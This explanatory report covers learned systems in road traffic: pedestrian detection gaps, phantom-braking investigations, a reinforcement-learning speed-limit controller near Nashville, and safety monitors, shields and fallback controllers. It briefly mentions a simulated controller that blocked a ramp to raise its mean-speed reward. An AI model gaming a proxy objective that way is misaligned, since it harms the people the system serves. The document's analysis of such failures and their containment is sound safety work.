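The researchers ran each combination at most three times and stopped early if a car repeatedly failed to respond, so the Honda's better result with white clothing at 10 lux than at 20 lux could be chance. The overall collision rates depend on the conditions they chose and aren't estimates of how often these cars hit people on real streets. Road workers also usually wear strips on fluorescent orange or yellow fabric, which might give different results from black. Still, the complete lack of response to the strips, in two cars and at every light level, is unlikely to be due to chance.

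With no street lighting and the mannequin dressed in black, high beams raised the Honda's speed reduction from 0% to 40% and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%.

### Children and people with darker skin

Some researchers have tested whether detectors miss certain groups of people more often than others. In the largest test described here, Li, Chen and colleagues ran eight research detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets (*Bias Behind the Wheel*, 2023). Two people labelled the pedestrians by apparent age and gender, and one dataset already had labels for skin tone.

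The measure was the miss rate, the share of labelled pedestrians that a detector fails to find. A detector finds a person if the box it draws overlaps sufficiently with the correct one. In the revised version of the paper, the average miss rates across the eight detectors were:

| Group | Daytime | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 19% | 38% |
| Children | 41% | 63% |
| Men | 17% | 33% |
| Women | 17% | 37% |
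| Lighter skin | 27% | 47% |
| Darker skin | 27% | 44% |

(The skin-tone rows come from only one dataset, so they aren't comparable with the others.)

Over day and night combined, the detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. Every detector had this gap, including the most accurate ones, such as Faster R-CNN, which in daylight missed 4.5% of adults and 25% of children. Li and colleagues found that children and missed pedestrians both tend to occupy smaller boxes in the images, so size probably explains at least part of the gap. The night-time figure for children is less certain because, judging by the percentages, it is based on only about 70 children.

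The evidence on skin tone is much weaker. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, grouped pedestrians in BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, by lighter or darker skin tone and found that detectors performed worse on the darker group. Neither the time of day nor objects blocking the view explained the difference.

In the revised version of *Bias Behind the Wheel*, which used the same dataset, the average miss rate is 0.44 points higher for people with darker skin, which is not statistically significant. The first version had seemed to confirm such a gap, reporting a difference of 7.5 points, but two of the eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, accounted for all of it, with gaps of 31 and 28 points. The other six had almost no gap on average. In the revision, YOLOX's daytime miss rate for darker-skinned pedestrians fell from 35% to 4%. Both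 detectors' miss rates for other groups also fell, which suggests that the researchers changed how they ran or scored the two detectors.

King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* still repeats the original figure and attributes a large part of the problem to training images that feature more light-skinned people. Such an imbalance could make detection worse for darker-skinned pedestrians, but the revised results no longer contain a gap by skin tone.

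*Bias Behind the Wheel* doesn't settle the question either. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested a different detector on FACET, a set of photographs with finer skin-tone labels. With 1,000 images for each skin tone, the detector generally found lighter-skinned people more often, but its confidence scores for the people it found didn't differ significantly. Unexpectedly, it favoured lighter skin in good light but performed about equally for lighter and darker skin in dim light. Whether a gap appears therefore seems to depend on the detector, the images and the measure.

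None of these experiments tested a car on sale. A production system processes video and may also have radar, so missing a child in one image doesn't mean the car will hit the child. If a detector missed a child in 41% of images and each image were independent, it would miss the child in ten images in a row only about once in 7,500 times. But successive images are far from independent, because a child who is small and poorly lit in one image will still be so a tenth of a second later. The real chance of ten misses in a row therefore lies somewhere between 1 in 7,500 and 41%.

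### Unfamiliar roads and narrow tests

A detector can perform well in development but badly on the road because road conditions differ from its training data. Researchers call this distribution shift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network misses 5% of pedestrians by day and 40% at night. If 10% of the pedestrians in the developer's images appear at night, the overall miss rate is 8.5%. If the cars then encounter 30% of their pedestrians at night, the rate rises to 15.5%, even though the network is the same.

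That example assumes the developer has enough night images to know about the problem. Rare conditions may hardly appear in the data. Li and colleagues wanted to compare weather conditions but had to leave out fog and snow because their four datasets contained so few examples. A developer who relied on the same images would have little idea how the detector performs in a snowstorm.

More data won't always help, because several networks can fit the same data equally well for different reasons, a problem called underspecification. One network might recognise a pedestrian mainly by the whole body's outline, and another by the contrast between the torso and the background. Both could detect every mannequin in plain dark clothes, then behave quite differently when someone adds reflective strips. The developer would have no reason to prefer either network based on the original test.

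Before its clothing study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) had rated the Subaru Forester "superior" and the Honda CR-V "advanced" for pedestrian braking at night, using mannequins in black shirts and blue trousers. The two cars then performed very differently in the clothing tests. But the CR-V also failed to slow for plain black clothing with low beams and no street lighting, so clothing can't explain the whole difference. The cars also have different sensors, headlights and braking rules, so the experiment can't isolate the neural network's contribution.

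Kidd and Spivey worry that standard mannequins may encourage manufacturers to design their algorithms too narrowly. A safety rating is also a proxy objective. A car maker that tunes its software to stop for the standard mannequin will get a better rating, and usually a safer car, but it has less reason to make the software stop for pedestrians in clothing that the test doesn't include. Kidd and Spivey recommend that testing organisations vary the mannequins' outfits.

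Adjusting the threshold is a poor remedy for either problem. If the network gives a person in reflective strips a score close to zero, a threshold low enough to include that person would also let through many shadows and road signs.

### Cars that brake for nothing

In the United States, drivers can report unexpected braking to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. If the agency finds a pattern, it opens a preliminary evaluation, which it may upgrade to an engineering analysis. It must take this second step before it can demand a recall.

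The investigation with the most reports covered about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. It examined unexpected slowing under adaptive cruise control and under Tesla's more extensive Autopilot and Full Self-Driving functions, so not all of the reports concern ordinary driver assistance. It didn't cover emergency braking. NHTSA (2026) counted 1,182 complaints from drivers and about 25,900 reports in total, mostly from Tesla's own records, but no crashes or injuries. Typically, a car on a fast road lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the slowing.

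NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action, citing the low demonstrated hazard, but said that closing it wasn't a finding that no safety defect exists. Complaints had dropped to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, after Tesla changed the software. They had also risen with publicity, including when the investigation opened, so they are only a rough guide to how often the cars braked.

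Honda's cases involve emergency braking and are more serious. In 2024 NHTSA began an engineering analysis of about 3 million CR-Vs and Accords. It had received 1,294 complaints from drivers. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, gives 2,876 complaints, which is probably the total from all sources. Counting Honda's own reports, NHTSA knew of 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. NHTSA (2025) opened a second analysis, of the Honda Insight and Passport, which covers 295,125 vehicles and 475 reports, including three alleged crashes. Both cases appear to still be open in late 2026, with no recall.

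Honda told the regulator that some customers may not have understood the system's limitations, but many drivers said dealers either couldn't reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. In 2026 a jury found for Honda in a class action over some of the CR-V and Accord models, according to *Honda Wins Phantom Braking Lawsuit Trial*. Honda had argued that a braking system can be imperfect without being defective.

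False braking is potentially more dangerous in a heavy lorry. In 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into Freightliner and Western Star trucks. Of the early reports, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death, according to *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* in Land Line, an American truckers' magazine. Some trucks reportedly came to a complete stop in a traffic lane. That investigation was also still active in late 2026, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article about federal braking rules.

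The Tesla reports include no crashes, possibly because the cars slowed down rather than stopped. If the following driver brakes in the same way as the car ahead but reacts 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by the change in speed multiplied by 1.5 seconds. That is about 13 metres when the car ahead loses 20 mph, and about 46 metres when it stops from 110 km/h. A driver following 20 metres behind would therefore avoid a car that slowed by 20 mph but hit one that stopped.

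### Was machine learning at fault?

The public records of these investigations don't show that a learned module caused the braking. The evidence is strongest in the Tesla case. Sunlight and shadows could plausibly cause errors in a neural network that processes camera images, and NHTSA noted that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with its switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Removing the radar would take away a check on camera errors. But the change also affected the conventional software that combined data from the two sensors, and NHTSA didn't say which part was responsible.

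Tesla's software updates don't show whether its network improved. Tesla could have reduced complaints about false braking by retraining the network, raising a threshold or requiring an object to appear in more images before the car responded. The last two changes would not have improved the network and might have increased missed detections, which drivers rarely notice or report.

A recall by the truck maker Paccar has a much clearer cause, an ordinary software fault. Land Line reports that the radar software in some Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks failed to save its settings and reverted to a default that gave the wrong position for the radar on the truck. The software could then treat slow or stationary objects in the left lane as being in the truck's path. Paccar recalled more than 6,000 trucks, although it estimated that only 0.1% had the fault and it knew of no injuries.

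Braking caused by a lost radar setting would feel the same to the driver as braking caused by a neural network's mistake about a shadow. Telling the two causes apart requires the sensor recordings, the network's scores and the software version running at the time. A complaint that the car "braked for nothing" contains none of these, and a dealer is unlikely to reproduce the event by driving the car around the block.

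### Crashes prevented and crashes caused

IIHS estimates that emergency braking prevents up to half of all front-to-rear crashes. Suppose that without it, one car in 200 would hit the vehicle ahead in a given year (an invented figure). The 3 million Hondas under investigation would then have 15,000 such crashes a year, and braking would prevent up to 7,500 of them. NHTSA's count of 47 crashes covers several years. Even if drivers reported only one in twenty, the true total would be 940, still far below the number prevented.

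When a car with emergency braking brakes for nothing and causes a crash, it is usually hit from behind. A study that counts only how often such cars run into other vehicles would therefore miss the crashes that false activations cause. Those crashes may also harm people who get no benefit from the system, such as a motorcyclist following a car that suddenly stops.

The IIHS clothing article reports that emergency braking reduces pedestrian crashes of all severities by 27% but has a negligible effect on dark roads. Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in darkness, so the reduction in deaths could be considerably smaller. When the system misses someone, that person is usually no worse off than if the car had no emergency braking, unless the driver has come to rely on it. A driver who pays less attention because the car can brake for pedestrians may not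 notice a road worker in reflective strips whom they might otherwise have spotted easily.

NHTSA's stricter performance standard for emergency braking, which includes braking for pedestrians, was due to apply to new passenger vehicles from September 2029. In late 2026 the agency postponed it to September 2031 for major manufacturers, saying the technology had progressed less than it expected. Almost all new passenger vehicles already have some form of emergency braking, so the delay mainly affects how well it must work.

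## What has happened when learned controllers ran on real roads?

Most of the learned controllers described so far ran only in simulation. On 8 March 2024, one began setting the speed limits on a 17-mile stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, that carries about 160,000 vehicles a day. It controls 67 variable speed limit signs, 34 westbound, towards Nashville, and 33 eastbound, and updates each one every 30 seconds. Zhang and colleagues at Vanderbilt University, who developed it, describe it as the first field deployment of its kind.

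The signs went live on 20 June 2023, before the learned policy was introduced. A conventional algorithm initially set each limit close to the slowest traffic speed nearby, so a comparison that starts in June 2023 mostly measures the effect of having variable limits at all. Measuring the effect of learning requires comparing traffic before and after March 2024.

### What the policy is trained to do

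Every sign uses the same neural network, which takes five inputs. Four are the average traffic speed and the occupancy (the share of time that a vehicle is in front of the sensor), measured at the sign itself and at the next sign upstream. The fifth is the limit that the next sign downstream is about to show. The network outputs a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The software starts with the sign furthest downstream and works upstream, so each choice can account for the limit drivers will see next.

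The reward has three terms, for which Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023), in *MARVEL*, give the formula:

reward = 0.2 × adaptability + 0.3 × safety + 0.5 × mobility

- Adaptability is −10 if traffic is moving at 35 mph or less and the sign doesn't show 30, and otherwise zero.
- Safety is positive when limits step down gradually towards slow traffic. It is negative when a limit drops by more than 10 mph from one sign to the next, and a 20 mph drop scores −4.
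- Mobility is (e^(*v*/70) − 1) / (e − 1), where *v* is the traffic speed up to 70 mph. It rises from 0 in standing traffic to 1 at full speed.

The strongest incentive is to show 30 as soon as traffic slows to 35. Failing to show 30 in a jam subtracts 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, while mobility can add at most 0.5. Mobility has the largest weight, but the terms have different ranges, so their weights alone don't determine their importance.

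The reward doesn't include crashes. Its safety term is a proxy, based on the idea that drivers who slow down in stages are less likely to run into the back of a queue. Its mobility term resembles mean speed, the proxy that led a simulated controller to block a ramp. This policy can do much less damage that way, because it can't post a limit below 30 and drivers can ignore the limits it posts.

The team trained the controller on a simulated seven-mile stretch of the westbound road, with eight signs upstream of a busy on-ramp. Traffic was heavy for an hour and then fell by half, so that a jam formed and cleared. The team expected few drivers on the real road to obey the signs, so only 5% of the simulated drivers did. Those drivers also slow the cars behind them, so the signs can affect more than 5% of traffic. A training run took about twelve and a half hours on one desktop computer.

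The team then tested the policy on 34 simulated westbound signs, with compliance of 5%, 50% and 100%. It reported that mobility, measured by queue length, was 58.6% better than with the conventional algorithm, and that safety was 63.4% better than with no control. The safety measure was how sharply speeds varied along the road, not the number of crashes.

### Four rules and five signs

Four rules restrict what the signs can show. The federal manual on traffic signs allows a drop of at most 10 mph between neighbouring signs as drivers approach slow traffic. The control centre wants limits close to actual traffic speeds, so that staff can easily explain them to motorists. Some stretches have a permanent maximum of 55 or 65 mph instead of 70. A local design rule forbids a "bounce", where one sign shows a higher limit than the signs on either side of it.

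The software enforces the first rule by masking, which removes forbidden options before the policy chooses. It enforces the other three with safety guards, which are fixed rules that override a learned module's output when it breaks a limit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers pass five signs in order and there is a jam at the fourth. All figures are in mph:

| Sign | Traffic speed | First preference | After masking | After speed matching | After local maximum | Posted |
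|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 44 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 3 | 36 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 22 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 58 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 55 | 55 |

At sign 5, past the jam, the policy selects 70 mph, but the road's maximum is 55. Sign 4 shows 30, which needs no correction. At sign 3 the policy would select 50, but that would mean a 20 mph drop to sign 4, so masking leaves only 30 and 40.

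At sign 2, the policy picks 30 although traffic is moving at 44. Speed matching raises this to 50, the next multiple of ten above the traffic speed. The signs on either side show 40, so the last guard lowers sign 2 to 40. This partly reverses the speed-matching correction and leaves the sign below its traffic speed.

Speed matching also has a gap because it checks a speed limit of 30, or one of 70 in dense traffic, but nothing in between. It would allow a limit of 50 even if traffic were crawling at 20.

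The published descriptions of the bounce rule differ. In *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the rule lowers the middle sign to the smaller of its neighbours' limits, while in the team's 2025 paper it uses the larger. If the neighbours show 30 and 50 mph, the middle sign would show 30 mph under the first version and 50 mph under the second.

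### How a new version reaches the road

After the simulation tests, the team ran the policy on live sensor data without connecting it to the signs. This shadow running lasted from at least 1 January 2024 until the launch in March, and the team refined the guards when it found unsatisfactory behaviour. Shadow running can reveal a badly chosen speed limit, but not how drivers would respond to it, because they never see it.

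Each later version first runs on live data at Vanderbilt for about a month. It is then connected to the control centre's software for acceptance tests, which compare its responses with a checklist. Even after release, the control centre's software checks the learned system's speed limits against the rules again before posting them on the signs.

By December 2024 the team had put 16 software releases through this process, some of which refined the speed-limit algorithm. The road results are therefore averages over several versions of the controller.

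### How often did the policy's choice stand?

Zhang and colleagues examined about 34 million decisions from the first six months. The table gives the percentage that no safety guard changed:

| Signs included | Direction | Whole day | Peak hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Westbound | 81.3 | 78.4 |
| All | Eastbound | 87.4 | 84.4 |
| Only those with a 70 mph maximum | Westbound | 98.4 | 93.0 |
| Only those with a 70 mph maximum | Eastbound | 97.6 | 86.5 |

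The large gap between the two sets of signs exists because training treated all signs as identical. On the real road, six signs in each direction have a lower maximum. When traffic is light, the policy picks 70 for those signs too, and a guard has to lower it. This is harmless while the guard works, but without it, about one in six westbound decisions would have resulted in a sign showing a limit above the legal maximum.

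The 98% figure is also inflated because it covers the whole day, including many quiet hours when 70 is obviously right. In the eastbound peak, when choosing a limit is harder, the guards changed 13.5% of decisions, mostly because the limit didn't match the traffic. This may be because the team trained and tested the policy on simulated westbound traffic, though the paper doesn't examine this. Masking isn't counted as a change either, so the decision for sign 3 in the example would count as unchanged.

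CPS-VO's notice *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* lists "98% effectiveness", "with minimal need for intervention", among the system's achievements. But a controller could follow every rule without improving safety.

### Better and faster warnings

The best evidence for learning comes from a direct comparison of the learned policy with the conventional algorithm. On 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, the learned policy controlled the signs while the conventional algorithm ran in the background. The team used data from 276 cameras, which track individual vehicles on part of the road, to reconstruct what drivers would have met. A warning counted as correct if a sign showed 30 before a driver reached traffic moving slower than 30.

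The learned policy gave a correct warning 88.6% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the conventional algorithm, so it missed fewer than half as many warnings. False warnings were about equally rare, at 1.6% and 1.7%.

This test closely resembles the training reward, which penalises the policy for not showing 30 in slow traffic. The result is good evidence that the policy's training carried over from simulation to a real road. It doesn't show that drivers slowed down or that fewer of them crashed.

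The measured success rate also depended on the equipment. When the team judged the policy by the radar data it uses as input, its success rate appeared to be 98.0%. An operator without the cameras would have put missed warnings at 2% instead of 11%. Feeding the camera data to the same policy raised its true success rate to 94.0%, so better detection alone added more than five percentage points.

The policy also responded faster to unexpected congestion, such as the queue behind a crash. Across 546 such events, the conventional algorithm took an average of 2.15 minutes to respond, and the learned policy took about 75% less time, a difference of roughly 1.6 minutes. At the traffic flow used in training, about 200 vehicles would pass a sign in those 1.6 minutes. Reports in the control centre's own records came more than nine minutes after an event began. Some staff now treat an unexpected change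 in the signs as a hint to check the cameras.

Machine learning may not explain all of the increase in speed. The conventional algorithm activates only after traffic has crossed a threshold for a set time. According to the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025), the new system allowed the wait before activation to drop from 3 minutes to 30 seconds. An engineer could also shorten the wait in a conventional rule, although that might cause more false warnings.

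### Did crashes fall?

The developers claim that the variable speed limits cut the crash rate by 26%, based on comparing the year before the signs went live with the year after. The learned policy controlled the signs for only the last three and a half months of that second year, so the figure can't be credited to learning.

The 26% figure is also a doubtful measure of the signs' effect. When the signs were showing reduced limits, crashes fell from 18.4 to 15.8 a month, or 14%. At other times they rose from 23.6 to 26.5 a month, or 12%. The monthly total barely changed, from 42.0 to 42.3, while traffic grew by 6.6%. The paper doesn't show how the 26% was calculated, but adding the 14% fall to the 12% rise gives that number. Dividing one after-to-before ratio by the other, a more usual method, would give a reduction of about 24%.

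Both calculations assume that crashes would have risen equally in both groups without the signs. The groups are also uncertain, because there were no signs in the first year and the team had to run old sensor data through the algorithm to work out when the signs would have shown reduced limits.

The title of the U.S. Department of Transportation's later *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) credits the AI system with a 14% reduction in crashes, but omits that the original claim covered only times when the signs were active.

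The state's own report does separate the periods. It compares each with the same months in earlier years:

| Measure | First summer of signs (June–Sept 2023) | Conventional control (Sept 2023–Feb 2024) | Learned policy (March–Dec 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary crashes | −18% | −1% | −16% |
| Rear-end crashes | −17% | 0% | −23% |
| Serious-injury crashes | 6 to 4 | 14 to 17 | 27 to 30 |
| Fatal crashes | 2 to 1 | 5 to 3 | 9 to 8 |
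| Estimated cost of crashes | −30% | −18% | +14% |
| Westbound travel time | +3% | +2% | +7% |

The first two columns both predate the learned policy. Rear-end crashes fell most under learning, which is encouraging because warnings of slow traffic should prevent that type of crash. The fall of 152 is too large to plausibly be chance alone. But total crashes fell just as much in the first summer, without learning, and the periods cover different seasons and have no comparison road. Stantec, the consultancy that evaluated the project, also managed it.

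The changes in deaths and serious injuries are small enough to be chance. The $32 million rise in cost is harder to explain. The Tennessee Department of Transportation attributes it mainly to serious injuries, but it values a serious-injury crash at about $1.25 million, so three more would account for less than $4 million of the increase.

A more independent evaluation came from the University of Tennessee, though the same department funded it. Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, used three other motorway sections around Nashville to predict how many crashes would have happened without the signs. They counted 1,130 rear-end crashes, 14% fewer than the 1,314 predicted, and 3% fewer sideswipes than predicted.

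The developers reported that secondary crashes, those caused by an earlier crash, fell 50% in the first year. Gu and Han found a much smaller fall over nearly the same period, from 97 to 78, or 20%.

Their report gives an 18% reduction in serious-injury crashes, but its table lists 34 after the change against a prediction of 29, which would be an increase. The 18% figure would be correct if the true count were 24, so the 34 may be a misprint.

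Gu and Han didn't evaluate the algorithm. They date the AI system to late summer 2025, while the developers and the state say the learned policy took control in March 2024. If the earlier date is right, the learned policy ran the signs for about two-thirds of the period that Gu and Han treat as "after", and their result combines control with and without learning. A reduction of this size can also occur without learning. Zhang and colleagues cite a Belgian study that found 20% fewer rear-end collisions after an earlier variable speed limit system was installed.

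All these counts miss many crashes. Over about five months, 36% of the crashes recorded by the cameras on Interstate 24 appeared in neither the control centre's records nor the police-based database. If the new signs help staff notice more crashes, the number recorded could rise even as the actual number falls.

The two evaluations also gave different estimates of the benefits of the wider project, which includes other road technology. The state calculated benefits of 4.98 times the cost, while Gu and Han calculated 1.13 times. The state assumed a longer project life and a lower discount rate, and valued each death at $13.2 million. Gu and Han left out fatal crashes because there were too few to support a claim.

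### Slower journeys

Gu and Han found that peak-hour delay per mile rose by 41% westbound and about 10% eastbound after the speed-limit signs were switched on. Congestion began 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer. They think the system's cautious settings probably caused this.

The signs may not have caused most of this. Westbound traffic was growing, and the average peak journey had already lengthened by 3.6 minutes in the year before the launch. It lengthened by another 2.8 minutes in the first year with signs, then shortened by about a minute in the second. Gu and Han used other roads to adjust the crash figures but not the delay figures.

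The simulation had predicted much better mobility under the learned policy than under conventional control, but the road results show no evidence of this. The state's figures don't test the prediction directly, because they compare each period with years before the signs existed. Compared with those years, westbound journeys took 7% longer under the learned policy and only 2% to 3% longer in the two earlier periods.

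Driver behaviour could be part of the reason. Compliance was nearly perfect in the slow lane but poor and erratic in the fast lane, especially among morning commuters heading into Nashville. These compliance figures aren't equivalent to the 5% assumed in training, though they look far higher, because Gu and Han inferred compliance from average traffic speeds, so drivers stuck in a queue count as obeying the limit.

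### A hundred cars in the traffic

Cars with learned controllers had already been tested on Interstate 24. In CIRCLES, a federally funded project, four universities worked with Nissan and the state to test an AI-based cruise control that adjusted a car's speed to the surrounding traffic. They used 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues. The test ran from 14 to 18 November 2022, according to the timeline from I-24 MOTION, the project that runs the road's cameras. Zhang and colleagues say the controllers used reinforcement learning and call this the largest field test of automated vehicles meant to smooth traffic.

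The trial addressed the waves of braking that ordinary adaptive cruise control can amplify. A car that eases off early, instead of closing the gap and then braking hard, passes a smaller disturbance to the driver behind. Other drivers benefit without any new equipment, but they haven't agreed to take part in the trial.

Vanderbilt University (2023) reported a preliminary finding that one equipped car could influence the speed and driving of up to 20 cars around it. Twenty is the best case, and influencing other cars doesn't necessarily save their drivers time or prevent crashes. The finding also suggests how many equipped cars a busy road might need. The speed-limit policy was trained at a flow of 7,400 vehicles an hour across four lanes, so one car in 20 would mean 370 equipped cars an hour. If all 100 trial cars passed within one hour, they would make up only about one vehicle in 74.

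The five-day trial was also too short to measure safety. The speed-limit team later counted 42 crashes a month, and at that rate only about seven would be expected in five days, even along all 17 miles.

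## Which built-in limits contain a learned controller?

The Nashville policy can't post an illegal speed limit because fixed rules check its choices. Traffic signals have had similar rules since long before machine learning. Those rules are very good at preventing collisions between crossing streams of traffic, but they do much less to prevent unfair waits.

### How a bad request becomes a safe signal

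Suppose a learned module chooses the next signal phase and sends its choice to an ordinary controller. The main road has been green for two seconds when the module asks for a green on the side street. With invented but plausible settings, the controller then does the following:

1. It looks up the two phases in its table of conflicts. The streets cross, so it won't run both phases together.
2. It keeps the main road green for another three seconds, to complete the minimum green of five.
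3. It shows the main road yellow for four seconds.
4. It shows red to everyone for one second so that the last cars can clear the junction.
5. It gives the side street a green, eight seconds after the request.

If the module requested both greens at once, the controller would reject the request at step 1. The module can be quite wrong about which street needs a green without causing a crash, because it never times a yellow or switches on a lamp.

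Built-in limits already apply to requests from buses. A specification from the Iowa Department of Transportation lets a bus get a green light earlier, but not by cutting short another phase's minimum green, walk time or pedestrian clearance.

These steps protect people only if the controller and the wiring work. If a load switch sticks, the main road's lamp may stay green after the controller sends the command to turn it off. The conflict monitor can detect this because it measures the voltages at the terminals that feed the lamps. Under the American equipment standard TS 2 (NEMA, *Traffic Controller Assemblies with NTCIP Requirements*, 2016), the monitor checks for conflicting signals, missing reds, and yellow or all-red times that are too short. The monitor and the controller also check each other regularly. Iowa DOT requires another circuit that checks the monitor's processor and forces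 the fault state if the processor stops sending pulses.

When the monitor detects a fault, it overrides the controller and makes every signal flash red, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Control Systems Handbook*. CEN's European standard EN 12675, *Traffic signal controllers* (2017), defines the failure mode as flashing yellow or signals switched off.

### A simple controller that takes over

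Run-time assurance applies the same idea to other machines. A monitor watches a complex controller and hands control to a simpler one when the system is about to leave a safe region. The best-known design, the Simplex architecture, has a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered* (2025) explains that engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while it was running.

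Let *x* be the current state of the system and *u* the action that the complex controller proposes. The safe region *S* contains every state from which the simple controller can still prevent an accident. Reach(*x*, *u*) is the set of states the system could get to before the monitor's next check. The complex controller stays in charge only if

Reach(*x*, *u*) ⊆ *S*

which means that every state it could reach lies inside the safe region. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

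In an invented example, a car with a learned cruise controller approaches a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second. The simple controller brakes at 8 m/s², so it needs 25 metres to stop. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the learned controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². Before the next check, the car could travel 2 metres and speed up to 20.2 metres per second, from which it would need 25.5 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the simple controller when the gap is about 27.5 metres. At 26 metres, braking immediately would still prevent a crash, but waiting for the next check might not.

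On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the same calculation gives 53 metres. If the monitor can't detect whether the road is wet, it has to use 53 metres all the time, so on dry roads it takes over from the learned controller much earlier than necessary. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this problem by calculating the safe region for current conditions and choosing among several safe controllers. In their tests with mobile robots, the design stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults and when the complex controller had learned by imitation.

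Safety filters adjust the complex controller's commands instead of replacing the controller. A filter can cause chattering, where the command jumps rapidly back and forth. In a car, passengers would feel this as jerky braking.

A conflict monitor is a cruder version of Simplex. It reacts after conflicting signals have appeared on the lamps, and it falls back to flashing lights rather than to a controller that can manage traffic. Iowa DOT's specification includes a safeguard against losing the central computer that is closer to Simplex. If the computer doesn't contact a junction for a set time of 1 to 255 minutes, the junction returns to its stored timing plan. However, a central module that kept sending bad plans on time wouldn't trigger this safeguard.

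The monitor also needs correct information. If it uses the same neural network as the cruise controller, and that network doesn't detect the lorry, both will treat the road as clear. A second copy of the network wouldn't help much, since it would probably make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore favours checks that use a different algorithm or type of sensor, and it applies the Simplex idea to perception as well as control.

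### Shields for reinforcement learning

Researchers have developed a related method, shielding, for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) starts from a formal specification written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. A basic rule for a junction would be

□ ¬(main road green ∧ side street green)

where □ means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Software then uses this rule and a simplified model of the junction to work out which actions are unsafe in each situation. The shield can remove those actions before the policy chooses, like the masking on the Nashville signs, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. It doesn't need to know how the policy works.

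*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a shield in a toy grid world where a program had to avoid slipping into lava. The shield calculated the risk of each possible action and blocked those above 1% in one test and 0.1% in another. Both limits left only a few violations. Without a shield, the program earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training, so a developer who looked only at the reward could have missed the problem.

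A shield's safety guarantee depends on how accurate its model of the world is. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most shields assume exact knowledge of how actions affect safety, which developers rarely have. Its method uses samples to estimate a range for the probability of each outcome of an action, then plans for the worst case in that range. The resulting shield is safe with high confidence rather than certainty, and it becomes less restrictive as the developer collects more data.

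These recent experiments involve robots and toy worlds. The best figures for a learned controller on a real road are still those from Nashville.

### A ten-minute wait that breaks no rule

Suppose a learned policy keeps alternating between the main road's through traffic and its left turns, while one driver has been waiting on the side street for ten minutes. None of the usual checks detects a problem:

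| Check | What it prevents | What happens here |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict table | Greens for crossing movements | The policy requests one legal phase at a time |
| Minimum green | A green that is too short | Both main-road greens are long enough |
| Maximum green | One green that runs too long | The policy switches before the limit |
| Yellow and all-red times | A change that is too fast | The controller times every change correctly |
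| Conflict monitor | Conflicts, missing reds, short clearances | The lamps show a legal sequence |

A shield with only the rule against conflicting greens would allow this too. As *Follow the STARs* (2025) explains, a shield intervenes only if the system would otherwise be certain to violate its specification, and this policy never would. The European standard names four hazards, though it says there may be others: a missing red, conflicting greens, an incorrect signal sequence and incorrect timing. A correctly timed red that lasts too long isn't one of the four.

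A check for broken detectors might accidentally respond to a driver stuck at a red light. Iowa DOT's specification tests detectors for constant presence, because a broken detector may report a vehicle that isn't there. A car that stands over a detector for ten minutes would look the same. The controller would then put the side street on minimum recall, which requests a short green whether or not anyone is waiting. Under conventional control, that would probably release the driver, but a learned policy that had already failed to serve the driver's own request could fail to serve this one too.

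### Putting a number on the wait

An obvious rule against starvation is

□ (car waiting → ◇ side street green)

where → means "if … then" and ◇ means "eventually". The trouble is that "eventually" has no deadline. After ten minutes, or ten hours, the green might still come, so a monitor can never establish that the controller has broken the rule. With a maximum wait of two minutes, the rule becomes

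□ (car waiting → ◇≤₁₂₀ side street green)

Now the controller breaks the rule if the driver is still waiting after 120 seconds, and a guard can act in time to prevent it. With the settings above, changing from one green to another takes five seconds, so the guard must end the current green by second 115. Serving another phase before the driver's takes 15 seconds (two changes and a five-second minimum green), so the guard must block that option after second 105.

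Iowa DOT already requires a similar limit for buses, a lockout time between uses of the same priority routine. If nobody has set one, the controller must serve every phase with a waiting request before that routine can run again.

The limit on waiting time must be achievable. At a junction with four busy phases and these settings, a driver who just misses a green has to wait 35 seconds even if every other phase gets only its minimum, so no guard could enforce a 30-second limit.

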